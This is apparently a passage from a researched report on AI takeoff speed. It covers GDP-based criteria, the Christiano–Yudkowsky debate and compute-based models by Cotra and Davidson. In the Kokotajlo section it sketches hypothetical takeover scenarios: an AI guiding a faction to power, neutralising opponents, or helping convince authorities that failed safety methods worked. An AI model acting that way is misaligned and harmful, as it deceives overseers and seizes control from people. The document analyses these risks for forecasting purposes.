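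The choice of goods causes a similar problem. Take a fixed basket that costs $100, half of it spent on things AI can make and half on things it can't. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55, and $100 buys 1.8 times as much as before. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, and $100 buys about twice as much, so a further thousandfold drop in price barely changes the measurement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the related point that sectors with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of GDP, and that AI may bring new kinds of product for which no earlier price exists. It favors looking at physical expansion, such as factories and infrastructure, which is easier to measure.

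Erdil and Besiroglu worry less about measurement. They note that official agencies can be slow to include new products, as they were with electric cars, but that first estimates of GDP in large economies have not been systematically too low. Counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014. They add that energy use, chip production or military strength could still grow explosively even if the statistics failed. That is a good defence of their thesis, but it doesn't solve the problem for a definition of takeoff that relies on the statistics.

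In his comments on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky predicted that world output would stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. He argued that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the time went to bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. Similarly, an AI might be able to drive cars long before regulators allowed it onto the roads. On this view, by the time AI is powerful enough to get around the regulators and change the economy, it has no need to do so.

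He overstated this, since plenty of work, especially software, doesn't need a regulator's permission. But the criterion does have two conditions that are in tension. AI must be strong enough to double the world economy in four years, without leading in that time to AI strong enough to double it in one. The shorter the step from useful AI to superintelligence, the less likely the economy is to complete a four-year doubling first.

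### A point of no return before the growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of the AI Impacts test, later argued that the criterion measures the wrong thing. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he asked when people would lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, which he called the point of no return. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time to follow from them. He saw no reason to expect them to coincide, and thought it fairly likely that the point of no return would come first.

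Part of his argument was that to speed up the whole economy, AI has to do millions of jobs more cheaply than people do, and someone has to design products, test them and build factories. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could not do that, but it might be able to guide a political faction to power. Conquest can also be quicker than industrial change. Hernán Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. If its developers' safety methods had failed, an AI might not need to conquer anything. It might only have to help convince the authorities that the methods had worked, at a time when many respected people already believed so. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best AI out of the market, so that it would not show up in growth figures.

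Christiano had compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution running ten to a hundred times faster, and Kokotajlo used the same comparison to argue against him. By 1700, European powers already ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution conventionally starts around 1760, and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. If the analogy holds, conquest would also come before rapid growth in an AI takeoff.

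The analogy is loose, as Kokotajlo acknowledged. In the comments under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he and a critic disagreed about whether growth was already high by historical standards before 1700. Kokotajlo answered that he had picked 1700 because that was when an acceleration first became visible, and that the outcome was already settled by then. European expansion shows that power can shift before output does, but it took centuries and is little evidence of how often such shifts happen.

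Two scenarios in the essay show how the criterion could mislead. In one, people have years of warning, as weaker AI earns large profits, many companies compete, and small failures alarm the public. But new technology takes several years to spread, so an AI takes control before growth picks up. Growth later jumps from 3% to 300%, so the takeoff counts as fast despite the years of warning. In the other scenario, a government takes over the country's major computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of its thinking. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. This takeoff counts as slow because output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one, even though the dangerous moment came with hardly any warning.

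According to Kokotajlo, Christiano was not persuaded when they discussed the essay. He still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because he thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy a new AI across the economy in the months or years before a much better one appeared. He had proposed measuring takeoff by economic output because he thought it was a good indicator of other large effects, including military advantage.

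The main question is how long AI takes to spread, and the history of past technologies supports Kokotajlo's position. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's textbook *The Economics of Growth* reviews evidence that steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required costly reorganisation, and that output can fall before the gains arrive. Software spreads faster than steam engines did, but much of the world economy lies outside software.

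The weak-link argument also supports Kokotajlo's view, although it comes from an economist who expects AI to raise growth slowly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth depends on AI automating nearly all of the weak links, but that someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering and ordinary at everything else might add little to output, but a criminal could still use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

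Kokotajlo proposed replacing the output test with five conditions on the period before the point of no return. A takeoff would be slower to the extent that small failures give warning before catastrophic ones, the important AI systems differ from one another, awareness of the risk is widespread, many projects share in the progress, and the world is already changing rapidly and strangely. He admitted that none of these conditions has a precise threshold, but thought it better to work on sharpening a definition of what matters than to adopt an easy definition of something that doesn't matter. A takeoff may also be slow by some of the conditions and fast by others.

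## How duration, continuity and locality became separate questions

The words "fast" and "slow" cover at least four questions about a takeoff: how long it lasts, whether progress jumps far above its earlier trend, whether one project pulls ahead of all the others, and whether the economy changes before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. A takeoff can therefore be slow by some of Kokotajlo's conditions and fast by others. People usually picture a fast takeoff as one project making a sudden leap and finishing within days, while the economy still looks normal. In the usual slow takeoff, many companies improve their AI steadily for years, and the economy speeds up as they do.

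Four yes-or-no questions allow sixteen sets of answers, and these two pictures account for only two. The most important of the rest is a takeoff with no jumps that is over within a year. A commenter on the essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* gave an example in which developers only need to train larger models, an AI able to transform the world takes 3 × 10^33 operations to train, and superintelligence takes 10^34, about 3.3 times as many. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that training compute for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At that pace, developers would cover the gap in eight to ten months. Every model would be on trend, and people would still have less than a year between the first transformative AI and superintelligence.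 Such a takeoff could also be thirty years away, so it fits a long timeline as well as a short one.

These hypothetical cases cover the other ways of combining length, jumps and locality:

| Length | Progress | Who leads | Hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Smooth | Many projects | Several companies train ever larger models of the same kind and reach superintelligence within weeks of each other. |
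| One year | Smooth | One project | A company stops selling its best AI and puts it to work on research. The AI improves a little every week, and rivals never see how. |
| One year | Jumps | Many projects | A university publishes a far better training method. Every large developer adopts it within a month, and all their systems leap ahead together. |
| Ten years | Smooth | One project | A government controls most of the world's chip factories and improves its AI in small steps. Nobody else has the hardware to follow. |
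| Ten years | Jumps | Many projects | Three breakthroughs come several years apart, and each spreads through the industry before the next. |
| Ten years | Jumps | One project | A company finds a method that nobody can copy, then spends a decade building the power plants and data centres it needs to go further. |

Any of these could bring fast or slow economic change. In the first case, customers might receive each new model as a software update and raise their output within the year, or they might need more than a year to reorganise. The two familiar pictures also leave the economic outcome open. One project could make its sudden leap after weaker AI had already doubled the economy, and an industry could make steady progress for a decade while regulators kept its products out of most workplaces.

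### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky's comments on Christiano's essay led directly to a live conversation between them on the evening of 14 September 2021. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI (2021), posted the transcript on 22 November. The two men argued mainly about jumps, but several of their arguments also imply a duration for takeoff.

Yudkowsky took the leap from chimpanzees to humans as a sign that AI could leap too. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for skill with technology. Astral Codex Ten explained his view by comparing evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to open a sales department. Sales would leap once the company noticed the mistake, but on Christiano's view AI companies are already looking for every such improvement.

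Astral Codex Ten also converted the argument into calendar time. About seven million years of intermediate steps separate chimpanzees from humans, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of the history of AI since the 1956 Dartmouth conference is about one year. Yudkowsky made a similar conversion for a later step, the 10,000 years in which people went from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to being barely able to build AI. He translated that into a month, or possibly an hour. On Astral Codex Ten's scale, those 10,000 years come to about twelve hours. These conversions assume that AI research keeps evolution's proportions. There is no reason to expect that, and Astral Codex Ten called the comparison forced, but a year is still an oddly long result for the favourite example of a sudden leap.

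Christiano's claim that crude versions of a technology precede good ones also bears on duration. If some system could FOOM in a day, he argued, then years earlier there was a system that could have done it in a month, and the earlier one would have taken off first. Repeating the argument suggests that the first takeoff would be about as slow as a takeoff can be. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was roughly as fast as they were. At that point, he guessed, AI would take about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact. He also described doubling times that shrink from 12 months to 6 and then 3. If that pattern continued indefinitely, all the doublings together would take two years.

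Yudkowsky replied that self-improvement has a threshold, like *k* = 1 in Fermi's reactor. He also doubted that anyone could say when AI was "as fast as" human researchers, and asked exactly when in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting to know but saw no clear link to anything important.

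Astral Codex Ten pointed out a weakness in the reactor comparison. Neutrons escape or get absorbed, but an AI that improves itself keeps the improvement. Any AI that can keep finding improvements is therefore already above the threshold, and the important question is whether the next improvement takes more or less time than the last. This seems right, and it shifts the dispute from whether a takeoff starts to how long each step takes.

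Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of the conversation looking for evidence that would distinguish their views. Christiano predicted that Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had just released, would earn less than $10 million a year at first and then roughly double its value annually. He would be surprised by a product worth far more than its research had cost. He attributed the sudden success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, to a large laboratory entering a field of lone programmers. He expected AI to attract trillions of dollars before the end, which would leave few openings for similar jumps. His view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending reached $1 trillion in a single year after totalling only $100 billion in all of history before it.

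Yudkowsky would not have been surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two. He expected output to stay on trend until the end, and thought a dangerous prototype might never have earned any money. But he said that 10% growth clearly due to AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario, and that trillions in AI investment and revenue sounded close to impossible on his own model.

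This left the evidence lopsided, because a world that changes gradually and then ends looks the same, until the last day, as one that only changes gradually. Investment has since moved towards Christiano's picture. Sarma and colleagues estimate that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. But Yudkowsky's central prediction is about what happens after this gradual change.

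Readers instead moved toward Yudkowsky's view. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance of a slow takeoff by Christiano's doubling criterion fell by about 4% after the debate, to 69%. In a small survey with a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer rose from 5 to 7.

### A bet on a mathematics contest

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a disagreement that would resolve within a few years. It was about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest of six hard problems for school students. Christiano wrote up their forecasts in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

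Yudkowsky and Christiano had considered questions closer to their dispute. Yudkowsky named events he thought more likely under Christiano's view than under his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy and a $10 trillion training run. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but recognized that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the world was close to ending.

AI systems reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold in July 2025, and a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

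Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Had no AI won gold, trust in Christiano relative to Yudkowsky should have risen by only about 10%. The factor of 2 probably overstates what the result showed. One commenter thought 1.05 was more accurate, since neither man had studied the question closely, and Christiano largely agreed. Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%.

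Christiano said that the result had almost no earlier trend to break and that theorem proving mattered little to the economy. Companies had also invested little in it, he said, so the contest could not test his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. The medal is fair evidence about the timeline, that AI was improving sooner than he expected, but very weak evidence about how long a takeoff would last. The step from silver to gold in a year doesn't look like a leap from nothing. After the market resolved, one commenter admitted to having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

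### How often technology jumps

Both men had argued from past inventions, and each could always find another example. AI Impacts had tried to settle the matter by counting. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until April 2020) measures a jump by how many years early an advance arrived. For example, if a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and somebody reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in 5, or a jump of 95 years.

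AI Impacts examined 38 trends. It found a jump of more than ten years in 20 of them and a jump of more than a hundred years in 15. In 12 trends, at least one of the hundred-year jumps was also "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the break to be unmistakable. Only ten events lay behind all the large, robust jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists them:

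- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic that superconducts at an unusually high temperature

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) jumped, but that share is a loose upper limit for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to jump.

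Katja Grace of AI Impacts concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. Some of them fit Yudkowsky's argument well. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one made the flight in 1919, it crossed about four times faster than the best passenger liner, so gradual technical progress had produced a sudden jump in a result that people cared about.

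Other findings favour Christiano. Large, robust jumps accounted for only about 14% of the progress in an average trend. Jumps were much more common in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures (4.6 per trend against 0.7). Nuclear weapons released more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, but they were not clearly more cost-effective. This pattern roughly fits the view that the things people most want to improve tend to improve steadily. AI Impacts found no substantial jump in either of its two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, but two trends are too few to support a firm conclusion.

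Grace offered a quick observation that progress changed speed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those a change of speed coincided with a jump. This may be the most useful finding about the length of a takeoff, because a jump may be the first sign of a period of faster progress that lasts for years.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve one extends. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that Royal Navy ships had actually followed.

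### The argument over words

Any definition of takeoff that relies on continuity has the same difficulty. Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, defined a continuous takeoff as one that roughly follows what people would have expected from past progress. He conceded that this definition is problematic if history consists of growth modes, as Hanson believed. Someone in 1800 who extrapolated from the previous century's progress would have badly underestimated the next century's.

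When Matthew Barnett asked people who argued for "fast" or "slow" takeoff what they meant, their answers often differed. He collected about a dozen definitions. Bostrom's bands use clock time and Christiano's criterion uses economic growth. Tobias Baumann, another writer on AI risk, proposed tracking how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of economic activity grows. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, treated self-improvement as a matter of degree, from a whole world that improves its technology to one system that improves only itself. Barnett also pointed out that Hanson never expected AI to improve slowly.

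A wiki page, *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, sorts five positions by their answers to separate questions, which shows how little the old pair of terms could express. Yudkowsky expects a discontinuity and a single winner, Christiano expects neither, and Kokotajlo expects one project to get far ahead without a discontinuity. The page's table has no column for clock time because its compiler did not think that was the real disagreement.

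Meanwhile, "slow takeoff" had spread well beyond the people who knew Christiano's definition. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* complains that newcomers, especially policymakers, would think the term meant more time. The essay argues that a smooth takeoff might well finish earlier than a sharp one, because AI starts contributing to AI research earlier. In a sharp takeoff, developers make little use of AI in their research until near the end. The essay proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", as replacements.

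Christiano had made a related point in 2018, under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", and Yudkowsky called it disingenuous. Each has a point, because they held different dates fixed. If the arrival of superintelligence is fixed at 2040, a slower takeoff must start sooner, so AI will transform the world before then. But a slower takeoff delays superintelligence if the fixed date is instead when AI first becomes important, say 2030. Yudkowsky objected that people who expected a slow takeoff usually expected the big effects of AI to come later too, counting from 2021.

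New adjectives would not have solved the problem. One commenter replied that smoothness was the wrong thing to name, because the time between the first transformatively useful AI and the first generally superhuman one mattered most. Another noted that some people call a takeoff slow if it lasts more than ten years and others if it lasts more than six months, and preferred to specify a start, an end and the length of time between them. This commenter cared most about the period from when senior officials realize what is coming to when AI systems could take over if they tried, because governments would have to act during it. A third suggested plain labels such as "months-long takeoff".

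Putting figures on Christiano's own comparison strengthens the case for stating durations in numbers. If the Industrial Revolution took 150 years, one ten to a hundred times faster would take between 18 months and 15 years. Both durations count as "slow", but a government could pass and revise laws in 15 years and might barely finish drafting them in 18 months.

### Capability and diffusion

The RAND study by Sarma and colleagues distinguishes takeoff, which concerns how quickly AI's capabilities improve after it reaches human level on key tasks, from diffusion, which concerns how quickly those capabilities transform the economy and society. The study surveys existing arguments and adds no new measurements. Language models drafted most of the text under the direction of RAND's researchers, who checked and revised it.

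Sarma and colleagues describe three positions on capability, where the old debate had two. Some people expect steady improvement over years, with visible effects at each stage. Others expect automated AI research to compress years of progress into months or weeks. A third group expects bottlenecks in hardware, data or ideas to hold back even fully automated research, so that a decade or more might pass between AI that can do all the research and superintelligence. Christiano expected dramatic but continuous acceleration, which differs from the third position, although the word "slow" can make the two sound alike.

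The evidence on diffusion is mixed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but research on the Danish labour market found minimal effects from AI up to early 2024. Fast sign-ups for a product are weak evidence of how soon companies will reorganise around it. Those who expect rapid diffusion add that a highly capable AI might help with its own adoption, which past technologies could not do.

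Capabilities could improve gradually and still transform the economy quickly if companies put each modest advance to use at once. They could also improve rapidly inside a few laboratories while the economy hardly changed. People who expect a gradual takeoff generally think capabilities and the economy will change at similar speeds, while people who expect a rapid one think the speeds could diverge. If capabilities did improve rapidly inside laboratories while the economy hardly changed, outsiders would have little evidence of it, because the companies hold the most informative records of how much AI contributes to AI research, such as internal productivity figures.

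## Compute-based models of takeoff length

Compute-based models estimate how many years a takeoff lasts, from when AI can do a modest share of intellectual work to when it can do all of it. They divide the extra computing power needed to train the more capable AI by the rate at which developers increase the computing power they use.

Researchers had long used computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec based his predictions on the number of operations a human brain performs each second. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg used the same method around 2000, and both predicted the late 2020s. The method accounted for the computation needed to run a mind, but not the much larger amount needed to train one.

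### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra worked on the training cost at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (the "TAI" of the title), meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, using the methods of 2020. Her main formula is

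*training operations = F × H × KP^α*

*F* is the number of operations the AI performs in one second of thinking at human speed. *P* is the number of its parameters, the adjustable values that store what a neural network has learned. *H* is the horizon length, roughly how many seconds the AI must think before it gets useful feedback on its performance. *KP^α* is the number of these *H*-second stretches of experience that a network with *P* parameters needs in training.

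Cotra set *F* at about 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, and *P* at about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. She was least sure about *H* and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A year contains about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so *H* alone can change the answer by a factor of more than 10^7. Her median estimates run from about 10^31 operations for short horizons to 10^38 for long ones.

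Cotra based three of her six "biological anchors" on short, medium and long horizons, and the other three on the size of the human genome, the computation a brain performs as a person grows up, and the computation that evolution performed. She combined the six into one probability distribution over the computation needed for training, then forecast when developers would be able to afford it. Her median date was about 2050.

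Her method assumes that more computing power makes AI more capable. Epoch AI describes it as treating compute as a key bottleneck, which lets a measurable quantity stand in for AI progress. Yudkowsky thought this was fundamentally flawed because he expected some new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, finds that no such shift had happened and that performance had mostly kept improving predictably with scale. That is good evidence for the assumption over the range developers have covered so far, but weaker evidence about the hardest tasks, which lie outside that range.

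Cotra's report forecasts a date and doesn't estimate the length of a takeoff, but it contains the idea that such an estimate depends on. She thought that networks trained with short horizons could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable work, including customer service calls and routine programming. Other abilities might need training with horizons of months or years, which would cost vastly more. If so, useful AI would arrive well before AI that can do everything, and the time between them would depend on how fast developers could scale up.

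### Where Davidson's takeoff starts and ends

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, modeled that interval in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He measured it from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks, for example, include diagnosing the problem and planning the repair.

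Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. AI could "readily" do a task if organisations that made it a priority could profitably adapt their work to use AI for it within a year. To count as automating the task, AI must also run on enough chips to replace everyone who does it. The definition therefore covers what AI could do, even if no one uses it.

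This takeoff ends about where Bostrom's begins, with AI that matches people. Davidson expected superintelligence to follow in less than a year, mainly because so many AIs could work on better software. Models that cover only software progress describe that step in more detail.

Davidson admitted that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% it might already have transformed the world. At 20%, it could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. The choice of starting point greatly affects the measured length of takeoff. With his central settings, the model requires 5.4 orders of magnitude more computation to get from 5% to 100%, 4 from 20%, and 2.3 from 50%. If developers gained one order of magnitude a year, the same course of events would count as a takeoff of 5.4, 4 or 2.3 years.

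The period that matters for safety could be shorter than any of these. In laying out the case for a fast takeoff, Davidson suggested that AI able to give clear warnings of danger would probably come after the 20% mark, and that AI able to kill everyone would probably come before 100%. People might also see the warnings late, since companies take time to put new AI to use.

### Effective compute and the gap

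Developers can train better AI by using more computing power or by using it more efficiently. Davidson combined the two into *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If one operation with 2025 software achieves as much as ten with 2020 software, it counts as ten. For the largest training run in the world,

*effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent*

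Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. If each grows by a fifth of an order of magnitude a year, effective compute grows by three-fifths of an order of magnitude a year.

Davidson's distance, which he called the effective FLOP gap, is the difference in effective compute between training AI that can do 20% of tasks and training AI that can do all of them. His central estimate was four orders of magnitude, from 10^32 to 10^36 operations with 2020 software. He considered anything from one to eight possible, because the evidence is indirect and points in different directions:

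- GPT-3, a language model from 2020, used about 300 times as much training computation as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude.
- Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. By a heroic extrapolation, a brain ten times larger would gain about 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. An AI ten times larger might need 100 times the training, so this suggests two orders of magnitude.
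- If the first 20% of tasks need training with ten-second horizons and the hardest need one-month horizons, the gap exceeds five.
- Companies may find it so awkward to hand over part of a job that AI becomes useful only when it can do nearly all of it. That would make the gap smaller.

The comparison with brains is the least convincing because it relies on a single scale of intelligence. AI can be far better than people at some tasks while remaining far worse at others, which is a good reason to expect a wide gap.

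Dividing the gap by a steady speed gives the length of the takeoff:

| Growth in effective compute | Gap of 2 orders of magnitude | Gap of 4 | Gap of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders of magnitude a year | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years |
| 1 a year | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 a year | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 4 a year | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |

With the central estimate of the gap, takeoff lasts four years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, two years if it grows a hundredfold, and one year if it grows ten-thousandfold. At any fixed growth rate, takeoff length varies by a factor of eight across Davidson's range for the gap.

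### Once around the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson expected the speed to change during the crossing, since AI would attract investment and help with research. He calculated these effects with his Full Takeoff Model, which Epoch AI programmed. The model runs through a loop once in each small time step.

The loop starts with investment. Davidson assumed that the world would "wake up" to AI's potential once AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. Annual growth in the labour and equipment devoted to hardware research then rises from about 4% to 17%, and annual growth in the number of people working on AI software rises from 20% to 25%. World spending on AI chips doubles about every three years. The share of those chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a limit.

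This fixed trigger is one of the model's weaker parts, and Davidson called his assumptions about investment "hacky". He estimated that people earn about $50 trillion a year, so AI able to do 6% of their work could add roughly $3 trillion. But investors don't all wait for the same threshold, and spending has risen a lot without an obvious switch. Davidson put AI investment in 2023 at tens of billions of dollars a year, while the later RAND study put infrastructure spending by just four companies above $300 billion. Nobody measures the share of tasks AI could readily do, so even in hindsight it is hard to check whether 6% was the right trigger.

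The trigger also depends on beliefs about much harder tasks. Suppose someone raises their estimate for full automation from 10^36 operations to 10^39, but still thinks that 20% automation needs 10^32. This shouldn't affect the easiest tasks, but the model's code spaces all its thresholds in proportion to the gap between the two estimates. As a result, the requirement for 5% automation falls about twelvefold and the investment surge arrives roughly two and a half years sooner. Takeoff then lasts about 8.6 years, compared with 11 in a modified version of the code that keeps the requirements for easy tasks unchanged.

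To model how investment then improves hardware and software, Davidson fitted equations from growth economics to past data. He estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields roughly five doublings in the operations a dollar buys, while each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields roughly 1.25 doublings in efficiency. Hardware responds slowly to a surge, because a few years of higher spending add little to a total built up over decades. If annual spending growth jumps from 5% to 17%, the total takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year.

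Better hardware, better software and more money then increase the size of the largest training run. It grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, because developers can move chips over from other uses, and by about 0.4 once they have moved those chips. A gap of two orders of magnitude could therefore close in two or three years with no help from AI, mostly by putting existing chips into one run. A gap of four orders of magnitude would take about eight years.

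The size of the largest run determines which tasks AI can do, and AI then takes over those tasks in research as well as in the wider economy. The gain in output depends on what happens to the people who used to do them. If AI does a share *f* of the tasks and only matches the previous human output, people can concentrate on the remaining tasks, and total output rises by a factor of

*1 / (1 − f)*

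If AI can do an unlimited amount of the automated work, Davidson's central assumption about bottlenecks gives *1 / (1 − f)³* instead. Research output would be between two and eight times higher at 50% automation, and between four and 64 times higher at 75%.

Both formulas assume that people switch to new tasks instantly. If displaced workers could not switch at all, one factor of *1 / (1 − f)* would disappear, and the gain at 50% automation would be somewhere between none and fourfold. Davidson thought this assumption mattered most if AI replaced whole jobs. If AI does parts of many jobs, people can keep their jobs and spend more time on their remaining tasks.

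A simple calculation, which is original to this report and leaves out most of the model, shows how this feedback shortens a takeoff. Suppose that human effort alone raises effective compute by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, that AI speeds this up by a factor of *1 / (1 − f)*, and that *f* rises evenly from 20% to 100% over a gap of four orders of magnitude. Without AI's help, crossing the gap takes eight years. With it, each stretch takes (1 − *f*) times as long. Since (1 − *f*) averages 0.4 across the gap, the crossing takes 3.2 years. The rise from 20% to 60% takes 2.4 of those years, and the rise from 60% to 100% takes less than ten months.

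Davidson's full model gives a similar result, with AI's contribution shortening takeoff by a factor of about 2.5 and most of the acceleration coming late. The model limits AI's contribution because researchers need computing power to test new software, and laboratories and machines to develop chips. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI labour without extra equipment would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold but raise world output only about sixfold.

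Finally, better chips, better software and a larger economy make the next training run bigger, and the loop repeats. The model includes no delay between developing an AI and using it. If companies need a year to adopt each new system, AI helps later than the model predicts, though Davidson expected AI developers to adopt new systems faster than most businesses.

His estimate changed considerably as he added these effects:

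| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Four orders of magnitude at a steady 0.5 a year | about 8 years |
| Full model with human investment only | about 12 years |
| Full model with AI's contribution | about 5 years |
| Median of many simulations, which have a smaller typical gap | about 4 years |
| The same, allowing for AI research to be easier to automate than other work | about 3 years |

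### What the simulations gave in 2023

Davidson and Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs (Monte Carlo simulation). The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which accompanies the interactive version, reports a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median date of 2045 for AI able to automate all cognitive work. Davidson's summary gives 2.9 years and 2043. This difference is small compared with the spread across runs. In the runs behind the summary, the middle 80% of takeoffs took between 0.8 and 12.5 years, and the middle 60% took between 1.2 and 7.6. All of these durations count only simulations that reached full automation by 2100.

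The date now looks too late. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, John Crox compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data in 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it was growing 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Their main error was in software efficiency, which they had expected to improve by about 30% a year but which had improved by about 200%. Cotra had based her estimate mostly on one paper about image recognition, a task on which researchers had already found the easy improvements. She had warned that software efficiency was the part she had researched least.

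Crox's update of Davidson's model moved its forecast from the 2040s to 2030. Faster growth explains only part of the change. Crox also assumed, based on judgement rather than measurement, that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 operations to about 2 × 10^32.

The error about growth affects estimates of a takeoff's length as well as its date. At 3.6-fold a year, crossing four orders of magnitude takes just over seven years. At 10.7-fold, it takes just under four, so a takeoff could last only a few years even if AI contributes nothing to research. But developers can't raise their spending at the recent pace forever, so the faster rate might not last through a whole takeoff.

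### What stretches or shortens it

The most important input in Davidson's analysis was the computation needed for full automation. If that requirement is low, the requirement for AI that can do 20% of tasks can't be very far below it. Developers would also reach the gap between the two while they still had plenty of chips to move into their largest training run. When Davidson reran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 operations instead of 10^36, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years, with full automation in 2034. Evidence that AI is easier to build than he thought should therefore shorten estimates of both the time until takeoff and the takeoff itself.

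The size of the gap came second, and how well research divides among many workers came third. Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles progress. If a million AI researchers mostly duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiments, takeoff takes longer. Diminishing returns to software research and research tasks that AI can't yet do also lengthen takeoff.

The median takeoff is also longer when measured on AI research tasks (4.3 years) than on tasks across the whole economy (2.9 years). AI research may be easier to automate than other work. If so, AI would be able to do 20% of research tasks early, while progress is still slow. By the time it could do 20% of tasks in the wider economy, it would already be speeding up research considerably.

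Davidson found that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a wider gap makes takeoff last longer but end at an earlier date, because useful AI arrives and starts helping sooner. This gives a mechanism for the older claim that a smooth takeoff might end before a sharp one. The finding holds only if nothing else changes along with the gap. For instance, if companies struggle to fit AI into their work, takeoff could be slower, but AI could also contribute less to research, which would delay full automation.

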